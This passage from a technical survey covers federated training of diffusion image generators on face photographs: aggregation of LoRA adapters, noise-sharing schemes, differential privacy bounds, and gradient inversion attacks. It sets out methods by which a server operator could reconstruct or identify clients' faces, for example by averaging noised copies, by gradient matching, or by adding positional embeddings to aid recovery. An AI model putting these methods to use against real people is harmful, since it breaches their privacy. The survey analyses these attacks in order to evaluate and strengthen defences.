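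p₁² · B₁A₁ + p₂² · B₂A₂ + p₁p₂ · (B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

instead of p₁ · B₁A₁ + p₂ · B₂A₂. The mixed terms combine one client's B with the other's A, although no client ever trained those two together. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls them "chimeric".

Suppose each matrix is a single number and two clients count equally in the average. Client 1 has B = 1 and A = 1, and client 2 has B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the server should raise the weight by 1. But if it averages the Bs and the As separately, both averages are 0, so their product is 0 and the shared model does not change. Real clients usually start each round from the same A and B, which makes complete cancellation unlikely, but some error remains whenever the clients have changed both matrices in different ways.

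The server could multiply first and average afterwards. The difficulty, as *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) explains, is that the clients need an A and a B to continue training, and the averaged product does not generally split back into two matrices of the original size. With five clients and rank 4, the average can have a rank of up to 20. Researchers have proposed several ways around this:

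- FFA-LoRA fixes A at its starting value and trains only B. All clients then share the same A, so averaging B is exact. In the example, A would stay at 1, both clients would arrive at B = 1, and the average would be right. The adapter is less flexible, however.
- FLoRA places the clients' matrices side by side in one larger adapter. This is exact and allows clients to use different ranks, but the combined adapter grows with the number of clients.
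- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages A and B separately, calculates the error, and adds it to the fixed weights. This is also exact, but the clients need the correction as well as the adapter.
- FlexLoRA averages the products and keeps only the strongest components, as many as fit the original rank.
- *LoRA-FAIR* (2024) averages the matrices separately and has the server search for a correction that brings their product closer to the true average. *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA* (2026) points out that this takes extra computation and requires every client to use the same rank.

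Discarding the weaker components may remove little of the averaged update. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) applied the FlexLoRA approach to a model that matches medical images to text, and the components it kept held 94.6% of the update's energy, a measure of its total size. But clients with chest X-rays have much in common. Adapters for different people's faces probably overlap less, so the discarded part might include someone's distinctive features.

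The choice also affects privacy. With FFA-LoRA, the server needs only the sum of the clients' B matrices, so the method can be combined with cryptographic protocols that hide individual updates. To compute the average product, the server must receive either each client's A and B or products as large as the original layers. Flower, a federated learning toolkit, has an example that uses a cryptographic protocol to hide individual LoRA updates for Stable Diffusion, and its server uses plain federated averaging.

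### Combining adapters for different people

Exact averaging does not solve the problem if each client's adapter depicts a different person. In *Mix-of-Show* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), each client trained a LoRA on private pictures of one subject and shared it with a central server, which merged the adapters into one model. The server averaged the products, so there were no mixed terms. But for the six real-world (rather than anime) characters among the subjects, the similarity between generated and reference pictures fell from 0.761 with the separate adapters to 0.555 with the merged one. A model with no information about the individuals scored 0.471, so merging removed most of the likeness.

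Averaging n adapters reduces each one to 1/n of its strength and adds n − 1 others that have nothing to do with the person. Gu and colleagues made two changes. First, they gave the word vectors more capacity, so that the adapter had to store less of the person's identity. This raised the score of the separate adapters to 0.802, but averaging still reduced it to 0.634. Second, they replaced averaging with a method called gradient fusion. The server uses each adapter to generate pictures of its subject and records the inputs Xᵢ that reach each layer. It then looks for one set of weights W that responds to those inputs as the separate adapters did, by minimising

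‖(W₀ + B₁A₁)X₁ − WX₁‖² + ‖(W₀ + B₂A₂)X₂ − WX₂‖² + …

With both changes, the score fell only from 0.802 to 0.770. (The scores come from CLIP, a general image-comparison model, so they are weaker evidence of facial identity than face recognition would be.)

Gradient fusion needs no photographs from the clients, but it works only because the server can generate each client's subject from the adapter. This is fine for people who want to publish a character, but it would not protect the privacy of a clinic's patients, since the server's operator could generate images of them.

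*LoRAccord* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how strong a merged adapter should be. It solves a regression similar to that of an earlier method, RegMean, which fixes the strength at 1/K for K adapters. The best strength was below 1/K for CLIP and above it for medical models that combine images and text. *LoRAccord* therefore chooses the strength for each merge by checking how well the merged model agrees with the separate adapters on unlabelled inputs, which improved the average result by up to 8.8 points over RegMean. It did not test image generators, but its finding suggests that part of the loss in *Mix-of-Show* may come from the fixed total strength of the average.

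### Recent federated adapters for image generators

Clients can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping part of the adaptation local. In *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge*, Khan, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) let each client keep a locally tuned LoRA adapter alongside the federated one. Uploads were over 99% smaller than with whole-network averaging, and the FID on CIFAR-10 was lower than with the methods they compared against. Raising the adapter rank beyond a moderate size brought little benefit, and longer local training again made the clients' models diverge.

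Another option is to keep several shared LoRA adapters on the server, as in *Edge-Assisted Collaborative Fine-Tuning for Multi-User Personalized Artificial Intelligence Generated Content (AIGC)* (2025), which groups users of Stable Diffusion by their prompts. Users send encoded prompts, which keeps the plain text off the network. But encoding is not encryption, and an operator with the same encoder could compare the encoded prompts with encodings of likely prompts to guess the originals.

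*SPIRE* (Ozkara, Zhou and Diggavi, 2026) is closer to textual inversion. The clients train a shared diffusion network together, and each has a small vector that steers it towards that client's images. A new client adapts the network by training only a few hundred numbers, which it doesn't have to send to anyone. This avoids averaging the personal part, although the shared network still has to be trained first.

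A basic version is now easy to try. *Federated Diffusion Model Training with Flower (Quickstart Example)*, by aashmohd, provides code for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion with federated LoRA on 400 pictures of flowers. A demonstration this small does not show how well the method would preserve the variety of faces in real clients' data.

### Sharing a word vector: RELIC

Chen, Su and Li tested whether clients could jointly train the vector for a single word by textual inversion. This could help when each client has only a few photographs of the subject, perhaps all from one angle. They used Stable Diffusion 2 and simulated 50 clients, with five taking part in each of 30 rounds. In each round, those five clients made two passes over their own pictures, and the server averaged the resulting vectors. One dataset had 112 pictures of clematis flowers, and the other had 36 photographs of one person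 from CelebA. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they divided the 36 photographs among 50 clients.

The first problem was that a client's word vector reveals what its pictures look like. The server already has the public model, so its operator can add the vector to the prompt "a photo of" and generate similar pictures. This takes no more skill than using the generator normally. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with flower pictures from two clients, and the client with more pictures was easier to imitate. They did not measure the resemblance or show the test on faces, but the face-recognition score for textual inversion in the HyperDreamBooth study suggests that a vector trained on portraits would reveal the person's appearance.

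The second problem was averaging. The clients' own vectors produced recognisable clematis, but the averaged vector produced generic flowers. The average of two useful word vectors need not have a useful meaning. Averaging does not always fail, however. *Differentially Private Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Noisy Aggregated Embeddings* (2024) trained a separate vector for each image, averaged them and added noise for privacy, and the result still reproduced the style of the Paris 2024 Olympic pictograms. Averaging may work better when all the images share one strong style, as the pictograms do, than when clients hold flowers of different colours and shapes.

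RELIC, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, has two parts. The first splits the word into a shared vector u and a personal adjustment:

personal word = shift (from the client's image) + u × scale (from the prompt)

Two small networks calculate the shift and the scale, and both stay on the client. The shared vector should then capture only what the clients' pictures have in common. The second part, prototype alignment, keeps the meaning of the word consistent across clients. For each prompt template, such as "an oil painting of", a client averages the text encoder's outputs for prompts containing its personal word. It sends this average, called a prototype, to the server, which combines it with the other clients' prototypes. During local training, an extra term in the loss pulls the client's encodings towards the combined prototypes. The server still averages the shared vectors, although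 the paper's abstract presents prototypes as a replacement for averaging.

RELIC had a lower FID than plain federated textual inversion on both datasets, and its scores were fairly stable after 16 rounds. But each FID was calculated from only 50 images, too few to determine the covariance of the 2,048 features usually used for the score, so small differences between methods mean little. The sample pictures support the claim that RELIC captures the subject better, but they are a small selection.

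Chen and colleagues also claim "privacy guarantees", although their only theorem concerns whether training converges. Their evidence for privacy is that pictures generated from the shared vector do not look as if they came from a particular client, which covers only one way of using one part of the message. Clients also calculate prototypes from their personal words and upload them. These may therefore contain the details that the shift and scale were meant to keep local, but Chen and colleagues did not try to recover anything from the prototypes.

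A more basic limitation is that RELIC cannot hide the identity of a subject whom all the clients photographed, though it may hide each client's contribution. In the face experiment, all 36 photographs show the same person, and training is meant to make the shared word depict that person. The server can therefore generate the person's face, even if nobody can tell which client supplied which photograph.

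### Improving the server's model without sending it to clients: FedMMKT

All the methods above require each client to run the generator, which rules out many phones. In the system of He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedMMKT*, the generator never leaves the server, and clients need only ordinary classifiers that recognise images or texts. A round works as follows:

1. The server generates pictures from class names, for example "a picture of a Tiger lily", and a captioning model describes each one. Image clients receive the pictures and text clients the descriptions.
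2. Each client runs them through a classifier trained on its private data. It sends back the predicted class, a confidence value and a representation, a list of 768 numbers from inside the classifier.
3. The server takes a vote on the class of each picture. A client's vote has the weight 1/(1 + H), where H is the entropy of its prediction, so uncertain clients count for less. The server discards the picture if fewer than half the clients support the winning class.
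4. The server merges the clients' representations and fine-tunes the generator on the remaining pictures with their corrected labels. It leaves out the representations in 20% of cases so that the generator also learns to work without them. The clients retrain their classifiers on the same material.

If the server requests an image of one species and the generator produces another, the clients' votes can correct the label, so the generator learns to associate the image with the right species.

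He et al. tested this on flowers and food, with four image clients and four text clients. The server generated pictures with GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, and they measured how often a classifier recognised the pictures as the intended class.

| Training of the generator | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 60.4% |
| On its own pictures and captions, without clients | 73.6% | 67.8% |
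| FedMMKT | 81.2% | 77.2% |
| On the private data, centrally | 87.2% | 85.3% |

FedMMKT achieved over half of the improvement that direct access to the private data would have brought. Without the voting, accuracy on flowers was only 73.6%, no better than training without clients. The image clients' accuracy on flowers also rose, from 65.4% to 84.1%. With Stable Diffusion in place of GLIDE, the generator improved from 41.8% to 53.0%.

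He et al. report uploads of 2.35 MB per round. By their formula, this is the total for all eight clients, so each uploads about 0.3 MB, less than a fifth the size of the rank-1 LoRA adapter. Clients download more than they upload because they receive the generated pictures.

The method might suit a group of clinics that wants a generator to depict the facial signs of known disorders. Their classifiers could check whether a generated face showed the right syndrome, and no clinic would have to send a model trained to generate images of its patients. But the generator learns from its own images, so it would have difficulty with a syndrome it could not already depict at least roughly.

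He and colleagues argue that FedMMKT protects privacy because clients share neither private data nor model weights, but they did not test this with an attack. They also do not treat class labels as sensitive, though in a clinic the label is a diagnosis. If the classes were individual people, the votes would reveal even more, because the server could learn from them which of its generated faces most resembled someone in a client's collection.

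## Sharing noised or synthetic images instead of model weights

In FedMMKT, clients improve a generator without sending any weights. Other designs replace weights with images. A client can send photographs with added noise, run its own generator on pictures that the server is making, or send a batch of synthetic images once. These designs avoid averaging models that have diverged. However, the noise levels that give the best images tend to hide faces poorly, and some designs give the server a generator trained on a single client's photographs.

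### Dividing the denoising steps

A diffusion model settles the overall layout of a picture in the first, noisiest steps of generation and adds fine detail in the last ones. The server can therefore train on noisy images from all clients, while each client keeps the steps in which a face becomes recognisable. Allmendinger, Zipperling and colleagues (2026), in *CollaFuse*, split the usual 1,000 steps at a "cut point". Each client has its own network for the steps below it, and the server has a shared network for the steps above it. Training repeats the following:

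1. The client takes a photograph, adds noise up to a random step below the cut point, and trains its own network to predict that noise.
2. It noises the same photograph up to the cut point, then adds further noise to reach a random step above it.
3. It sends the server the resulting image, the further noise, and any labels, such as "blond hair".
4. The server trains the shared network to predict the further noise.

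To generate a face, the client sends the server the labels it wants. The server starts from pure noise, denoises it as far as the cut point, and returns the still-noisy image. The client finishes denoising it with its own network, and neither side sends model weights.

The noise added after the cut point does not protect the photograph, because the client sends that noise too. As Allmendinger and colleagues point out, the server can subtract it and recover the photograph as it was at the cut point. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the photograph has a weight of 0.95 at step 100 and the noise 0.32, so the face would be easy to recognise. The weights are 0.81 and 0.58 at step 200, and 0.44 and 0.90 at step 400.

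The client also draws fresh noise on every pass over its data, so the server receives many noised copies of each photograph. Averaging 100 copies reduces the noise to a tenth. With a cut point of 400, that would leave 0.44 of the photograph against 0.09 of noise, which is clearer than a single copy at step 100. The operator would first have to work out which copies come from the same photograph, though the labels would help. Allmendinger and colleagues did not test this attack.

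They tested image quality on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, with five clients that specialised in different hair colours, facial features or accessories. With cut points up to 200, the clients got better images than they would have by training alone. Above 300, the advantage often disappeared.

In their privacy tests, higher cut points gave more protection. A classifier became less accurate at recognising attributes such as glasses in the intermediate images as the cut point rose from 200 to 800. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a malicious client's reconstructions of other clients' pictures became clearly worse only from a cut point of 400. The settings that improved the images therefore gave little protection in the reconstruction test. Neither test covered the most obvious attack, in which the server's operator uses a diffusion model trained on public portraits to remove the noise from a client's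 photograph.

### How much noise hides a face

A worst-case calculation shows how much information can survive the noise. A 64 × 64 colour image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. If each lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible change is from an entirely black image to an entirely white one, which moves every value by 2. The distance between the two images is

2 × √12,288 ≈ 222

At the last of the 1,000 steps, where the noise is greatest, aₜ is about 0.00004, so the photograph's weight is √0.00004, or about 0.0063. This shrinks the largest change from 222 to 222 × 0.0063 ≈ 1.4, which is still about 1.4 times the noise's standard deviation of almost exactly 1. Someone who knew that the client had sent either the black image or the white one could guess which with about 76% accuracy.

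The calculation applies to one release of one image. Real portraits differ much less than an all-black image and an all-white one. Two portraits that differ by 0.5 at every value are 55 apart, which shrinks to 0.35 at the last step, and the same guess would be right only 57% of the time. Repeated releases make the portraits easier to tell apart. Sixteen copies with independent noise increase the ratio fourfold, back to 1.4. Larger images are also harder to hide. At 512 × 512 pixels, the largest change is 11 times the noise's standard deviation.

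A noised photograph can be fairly safe from reconstruction and still be easy to match to its original. At step 500, the same two portraits are still 16 standard deviations apart, so an operator with a collection of candidate photographs, perhaps from social media, could almost certainly tell which one the client had noised. If the original were not among the candidates, the operator would have to estimate 12,288 values, each obscured by noise more than three times as strong. A diffusion model could still turn the noised image into a convincing face, but many of the details would come from the faces the model had trained on.

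### A differential privacy guarantee from the noise

Patel, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees*, used the same kind of calculation to prove a differential privacy guarantee. Their scheme resembles CollaFuse, but the client sends each photograph only once and never reveals the noise. It works as follows:

1. The client chooses a step t₀ and trains a private network to remove the noise of steps 1 to t₀.
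2. It noises its photographs to step t₀ and sends them to the server with their labels.
3. The server trains a complete diffusion model on the noised photographs from all clients, so this model learns to generate noisy pictures.
4. To make a clean picture, a client takes a noisy one from the shared model and finishes it with its private network.

Let a be the value of aₜ at step t₀, and let C be an upper limit on the size of an image, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. The theorem states that the shared model satisfies differential privacy with

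ε = 2aC² / (1 − a) + C · √(8a · ln(1/δ) / (1 − a))

(The published formula has a different subscript in the first denominator, which must be a misprint, because only this version gives the ε that Patel and colleagues calculate from it.)

The guarantee is local differential privacy, which limits how well anyone who sees the noised photograph can tell which of any two possible originals it came from. It therefore holds against the server's operator as well as users of the shared model. The proof applies a standard result about Gaussian noise to a single noised photograph, and the same guarantee covers anything the server then computes from that photograph.

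The theorem assumes that the client sends only one noised copy of each photograph. The stated ε applies to each photograph rather than each person, and the labels have no protection. The guarantee also does not cover the client's private network, so a picture finished with that network could still reveal a training photograph.

With δ = 0.00001, the formula gives an ε of just under 8 for the worst-case 64 × 64 image at the last step, and about 117 for a 512 × 512 image. In an example with handwritten digits, where C is 10 and t₀ is 400, Patel and colleagues got an ε of 95. They acknowledge that this seems too large to be meaningful, and point out that ε is only 5.2 for a single pixel. The single-pixel figure is little help with faces, because face recognition uses many pixels together, and they calculate an ε of 72 for ten pixels.

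The test of the scheme used CIFAR-10 and two clients. One had 5,000 pictures of vehicles and 50 of animals, and the other had the reverse. The metric was the FID of the first client's generated pictures.

| Training | FID, vehicles | FID, animals |
|---|---|---|
| First client alone | 16.60 | 23.67 |
| Scheme of Patel and colleagues | 14.75 | 17.31 |
| One model on the combined data | 15.61 | 15.60 |

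Sharing noised pictures greatly improved generation of the kind of picture that the client had few of. But t₀ was only 100, which gives an ε of 45 per pixel. For a whole picture, the formula allows an ε of up to about 55,000, which is no protection. The experiment therefore shows that sharing lightly noised pictures helps, but not whether sharing would still help with enough noise to protect privacy.

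The 2026 conference version of *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* is much stricter, setting ε to 10 for a whole image, and includes CelebA. To achieve this on faces, the clients set t₀ to 850 and limit C to 35, which means scaling down the values of larger images. Collaboration still helped. A classifier trained on the generated faces correctly classified about 69% of real test images, compared with 49% when it was trained on faces from a client working alone.

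Attacks on this version had little success. Membership inference, which tests whether a given image was in the training data, did hardly better than chance. Against an unprotected model trained centrally on CelebA for 1,000 passes, the same attack had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.996. The researchers also tried to rebuild the photographs with two denoising models, and the resulting faces looked different from the originals. But one of these models had to rebuild men's faces after training on 10,000 images of women and 50 of men, and a real attacker could use a much better one. The researchers also compared the faces by eye, without face recognition.

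With a high t₀, the shared model contributes less. At step 850, a photograph's weight in the noised image is less than 0.03, so the shared model can learn only rough structure, and the client must learn most of the denoising from its own few photographs. Privacy noise also does more damage as images get larger, so *Personalized Federated Training of Latent Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* moves the scheme to a compressed space, where an image has fewer values.

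### Combining separately trained models at sampling time

Clients can also train complete generators on their own and combine only their predictions. In principle, this solves the problem of uneven data if each client's prediction is weighted by the probability that the noisy image came from that client.

An ordinary diffusion model cannot supply these probabilities because it predicts which way to change a picture, not how likely the picture is. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) describes a solution in which the network calculates an energy, a single number that is low for likely pictures and high for unlikely ones. The slope of the energy gives the usual noise prediction, and the energy itself can be used to weight several models against each other.

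Hahn and Lee (2025), in *Diffusion Federated Dataset*, used this connection to generate a shared synthetic dataset. Each client first trains its own diffusion model. The server fills a set of pictures with random values and sends them to the clients, which run their models on them and return the results. The server combines these into one direction s(x), the direction in which each picture x becomes more likely, and changes the picture slightly:

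new x = x + η · s(x) + √(2η) · noise

Here η is a small step size. The server repeats this until the pictures look like samples from the clients' combined data. Hahn and Lee intend the method for institutions that have enough computing power but too few images, or images that are too similar.

Each client keeps its weights and photographs but shares the outputs of its model, which has trained only on those photographs. A malicious operator could ignore the other clients and use one client's outputs alone to guide the pictures, which would then come to resemble the faces in that client's photographs. Hahn and Lee say that clients can add differential privacy to the method.

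Morshed and Boddeti (2026), in *Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data*, studied a harder problem, in which the generator has to produce combinations that no client has. For example, one clinic might have photographs of children with a rare syndrome and another might have photographs of healthy adults, while doctors need pictures of adults with the syndrome. Their method trains the generator so that its prediction for two labels equals the sum of their separate effects:

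f(adult, syndrome) = f(no label) + [f(adult) − f(no label)] + [f(syndrome) − f(no label)]

Here f is the output of a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model. In one version, every client receives all the other clients' models and adjusts its own so that the equation holds across them. In the other, each client sends its model to a server once. The server generates images with all of these models and trains a single new model on the images, with a penalty for departing from the equation.

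They tested both on images of coloured handwritten digits, split unevenly among ten clients. No client had images of half of the 100 digit and colour combinations.

| Method | FID, combinations in the data | FID, missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 15.02 | 20.02 |
| Hahn and Lee | 7.02 | 38.27 |
| Morshed and Boddeti, separate models | 7.33 | 9.29 |
| Morshed and Boddeti, single model | 8.49 | 9.15 |

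Hahn and Lee's method steers images towards the existing data, so it was the best at reproducing what the clients already had and the worst at producing anything new. The single model had a good FID on the missing combinations, but its images were less varied than those from the separate models, probably because it learned only from generated images. In a test with chest X-rays divided among four clients, the images were about as good as those from other methods, but a classifier trained on them was better at recognising diseases that occur together.

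Morshed and Boddeti did not test faces, where adding up separate effects may be less accurate. The facial signs of a syndrome can change with age, so adding the effects of "adult" and "syndrome" may not give a correct picture of an adult patient. The method also requires each client to trust whoever receives its model, because the recipient gets a generator trained only on that client's photographs, as with the FedDDPM method of Peng and colleagues.

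### Sending synthetic images or descriptions once

Some methods need only a single round of communication. In the simplest version, each client trains a generator and sends a batch of synthetic images. Ten thousand images of 64 × 64 pixels take up only about 0.12 GB uncompressed. But a generator trained on a few dozen photographs may have memorised them, so its synthetic images could be near-copies of real faces.

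*Navigating Heterogeneity and Privacy in One-Shot Federated Learning with Diffusion Models* (Mendieta, Sun and Chen, 2025) presents FedDiff, in which the clients train diffusion models and the server generates the images from them. Mendieta and colleagues also tested FedDiff with differential privacy. The privacy noise makes the generated images worse, so they added a filter that makes the images more useful for training the server's model.

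Many clients cannot train a diffusion model. In *One-Shot Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Local Model-Guided Diffusion Models*, Yang, Su and colleagues require each client to train only an ordinary local model, which then guides a large diffusion model that the clients do not need to access. A client could send even less, such as a list of averaged image features for each category. With faces, however, such a list could be as sensitive as a photograph, because if a category contains only one person, the average describes that person's face. Ünal and colleagues rebuilt patients' faces from similar vectors.

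A single round helps privacy because the server receives only one message per client and cannot combine information from hundreds of them, but nobody can correct a poor generator afterwards. Most of these methods aim to train a classifier, which needs images that are informative rather than realistic. Generated images alone also seem to be a weak basis for training a new generator, since Peng and colleagues got a worse model from them than from ordinary weight averaging.

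### Quality, traffic and computing compared with weight averaging

Allmendinger and colleagues compared CollaFuse directly with weight averaging on four datasets of small greyscale pictures, such as letters and clothing. They gave each of five clients different categories. They scored the results with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is similar to FID but more reliable with few images. CollaFuse had the lower (better) score in all 12 settings. For example, with 2,048 clothing pictures per client, the score (multiplied by 100) was 2.73 for CollaFuse and 4.24 for averaging. With 256 letters per client, it was 0.31 for CollaFuse and 4.43 for averaging.

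This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the denoising steps, because each CollaFuse client finishes its images with a network trained on its own categories, while the averaged model has to serve all clients. Some of the difference is probably due to this personalisation, as Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge. CollaFuse clients also sent 5 to 39 times as many numbers per round as clients did under model averaging, partly because the network had only about 200,000 weights.

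The CelebA run of de Goede and colleagues is a more realistic basis for comparing traffic. The table shows how much traffic each method would create for one client from that run (32,554 photographs, 14.9 million weights, 30 rounds of five passes). The figures are calculated rather than measured, at 4 bytes per number. For Hahn and Lee's method, they assume 10,000 generated pictures and 1,000 steps per picture.

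| Method | What leaves the client | Traffic per client | Generation steps the client runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | new weights in every round | 3.6 GB | all 1,000 |
| CollaFuse, cut point 100 | a noised copy of every photograph, plus noise, on every pass | 480 GB | 100 |
| Patel and colleagues, t₀ = 850 | one noised copy of every photograph | 1.7 GB | 850 |
| Hahn and Lee | its model's outputs for the server's pictures | 980 GB | all, for every picture the server makes |
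| Morshed and Boddeti, single model | its trained model, once | 0.12 GB | all |

Hahn and Lee state that their method needs less communication than averaging weights. That can be true for a large model and a small synthetic dataset, but Morshed and Boddeti note that the traffic has no upper limit because it grows with every picture and every step. In the example above, one generated picture requires 98 MB of traffic per client, more than the 60 MB needed to send the client's whole model.

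CollaFuse sends less data than weight averaging only if the network has more weights than the number of photographs × values per photograph × passes per round. For the CelebA clients in Allmendinger and colleagues' experiment, this threshold is 0.7 to 1.5 billion weights for a single pass, so CollaFuse would need about as much traffic as averaging for a model the size of Stable Diffusion, and far more for the small networks that most face experiments use. The client could halve the traffic by sending only the photograph noised to the cut point and letting the server add the rest of the noise. Rounding the noised images to 8 bits, as Vora and colleagues did with weights, would cut the remaining traffic by three quarters, though nobody has tested how this affects the images' quality.

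The saving in computing is more certain for generation than for training. With a cut point of 100, a CollaFuse client does a tenth of the work of generating a picture. Training takes the client as much computing as before unless it also runs fewer training steps, which Allmendinger and colleagues consider reasonable because the client's network has fewer noise levels to learn. Stronger privacy removes most of the saving. At t₀ = 850, the client runs 850 steps per picture, so a phone too slow to run a full diffusion model would gain very little.

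## Recovering faces from the updates that clients send

The server's operator can try to reconstruct a client's photographs from its update, a technique called gradient inversion. Researchers have rebuilt 128 × 128 pixel faces almost perfectly from a diffusion model's gradients. However, each gradient came from a single photograph, and the attacker knew the random noise used in training, which a server's operator normally doesn't. An adapter trained on one person is a more immediate problem, because the operator can use it to generate new pictures of that person without having the photographs or the prompts.

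### Why an update contains image information

The gradient of a weight depends on the number that the weight multiplies. Suppose a layer multiplies three pixel values, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, by one weight each, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in the layer's output, the gradients of the three weights are 0.4, 1.8 and 1.0, and the gradient of the bias is 2. Anyone who sees these four gradients can divide the first three by the last to recover the pixel values.

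Faces are harder to recover from real updates. A gradient from several photographs is an average over all of them, so the same division gives a blend. Also, most layers in a noise-predicting U-Net are convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, so their gradients add up contributions from the whole image.

Diffusion training also makes recovery much harder because the network receives only the noised photograph. An operator who recovered that exactly would still need the noise and the step number to get back to the original. Neither is perfectly hidden, since the loss compares the network's prediction with the noise and the gradient depends on both.

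### Gradient matching

Attackers usually search for the image instead of calculating it directly. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, give the basic objective:

x̂ = the image x′ that minimises ‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖²

Here g is the gradient that the client sent, w is the model's weights at the time, and ∇L(w, x′) is the gradient that a trial image x′ would have produced. The operator knows w because the server distributed it. The search starts from a random image. It computes the image's gradient, adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to g, and repeats these two steps thousands of times. For a batch, it adjusts several trial images at once and compares their average gradient with g.

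Very different images can produce almost the same gradient, so a close gradient match does not guarantee the right image. Many attacks therefore use a prior, which is knowledge of what plausible images look like. For example, the attacker can search over the inputs of a face generator instead of over pixels, so that every candidate is a face. However, a failed reconstruction may then be a convincing face of someone else, which makes the results harder to judge.

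Most studies compare the reconstruction with the original using four measures:

- MSE is the average squared difference between pixels.
- PSNR expresses the same error in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), so 10 dB more means a tenth of the error.
- SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS compares features from a neural network, and is 0 for identical images.

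None of them measures identity. A reconstruction can have the right pose, background and colours and still show a different person.

### GIDM: attacking a federated diffusion model

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*, developed what they describe as the first gradient inversion attack on diffusion models. They began by adapting two attacks designed for classifiers, DLG and InvG. On 128 × 128 faces from CelebA, the adapted attacks recovered roughly the right colours but no recognisable face.

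The GIDM attack uses the trained diffusion model as a prior. In the first phase, it searches for a starting noise that the model will turn into an image whose gradient matches the one the client sent. In the second phase, it stops generating images with the model and adjusts the pixels directly. In one CelebA example, the first phase took 8,000 iterations and the second took 1,500. Each first-phase iteration runs the complete denoising process, so with 1,000 denoising steps, the first phase needs about 8 million runs of the network to recover one photograph.

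| Attack on CelebA, noise and step known | MSE | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvG, adapted | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| DLG, adapted | 0.016 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| GIDM, first phase only | 0.0060 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| GIDM, both phases | 0.00073 | 0.04 | 0.91 |

An MSE of 0.00073 means a typical error of about 7 brightness levels out of 255, or a PSNR of 31.4 dB. The reconstructed faces are hard to tell from the originals. The second phase is essential for identification because, after the first, the colours and outlines were nearly right but details such as the shape of the face and hair still differed.

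The server's operator could realistically use the trained model as a prior, by storing early updates and attacking them once training ends. But Huang and colleagues trained this model on the dataset they took the target photographs from. If the model had already learned a target photograph, the search would have been easier than for a face it had never seen.

The more important limitation is that the server chose the noise and the step and sent them to the client. Training works just as well if clients choose them privately, as they do in normal diffusion training. For this case, Huang and colleagues developed GIDM+, which searches for the image, the noise and the step together. It adjusts the noise slowly and only in alternate blocks of 50 iterations, because changing everything at once makes the search unstable. The step is a whole number, so GIDM+ keeps a score for each possible step and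 uses the highest-scoring one.

GIDM+ worked only on 32 × 32 pictures of objects and animals, where it reached an SSIM of 0.54 and an LPIPS of 0.14. The better of the two adapted attacks had an SSIM of 0.25. The reported MSE of 0.36 is hard to interpret because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey square would have an error of at most 0.25. Huang and colleagues struggled to recover larger images when they did not know the noise.

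Keeping the noise secret matters much more than keeping the step secret. In a test on one CelebA image, the attack still succeeded when only the step was secret. This is unsurprising, because there are usually only 1,000 possible steps, whereas the noise for a 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values. Clients should therefore generate their own noise from a random seed that the server neither sets nor knows. This does not reduce image quality.

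### Larger batches and several training steps

Huang and colleagues reconstructed single images from single gradients, but in practice a client usually trains on many photographs for many steps before sending an update. The best evidence on how much this protects the photographs comes from attacks on classifiers, and it may not carry over exactly to generators.

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. The simulated clients fine-tuned LoRA adapters to recognise 20 celebrities from CelebA. The adapters' gradients contain little information about where each patch belongs, so the existing attack GIAS often returned jumbled faces. The researchers therefore had the server add trainable positional embeddings, numbers that mark each patch's place in the image, to every layer after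 the first. The clients train these too, and the embeddings' gradients help the attacker put the patches in the right order.

The table shows the results for 64 × 64 faces when the client takes one training step.

| Photographs in the batch | PSNR, standard model | PSNR, extra components | SSIM, standard model | SSIM, extra components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 22.4 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
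| 16 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The attack on the standard model worked poorly even for a single photograph. The extra components made a large difference for one or four photographs, but very little for 32. At 12.8 dB, the typical pixel error is almost a quarter of the full brightness range.

Badiya and colleagues still call their server honest-but-curious, because the architecture is visible to clients and does not reduce accuracy. This uses the term loosely, since an operator who wants photographs has a reason to choose this architecture. The CelebA results may somewhat overstate how well the attack works. The face generator used as a prior was trained on CelebA-HQ, whose photographs come from CelebA, so it may have seen some of the same celebrities. But the attack also worked on car photographs with a generator trained on a separate dataset, so it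 does not depend entirely on such overlap.

Training for more steps protected the images less than training on more images did. Each client trained on 16 CIFAR-10 images for two to eight steps before sending its update. The reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.24 for a single step on a batch of 16. The attacker simulated the client's steps one by one, which requires knowing settings such as the batch size and the number of passes. Treating the whole update as a single step lowered the PSNR by more than 2 dB.

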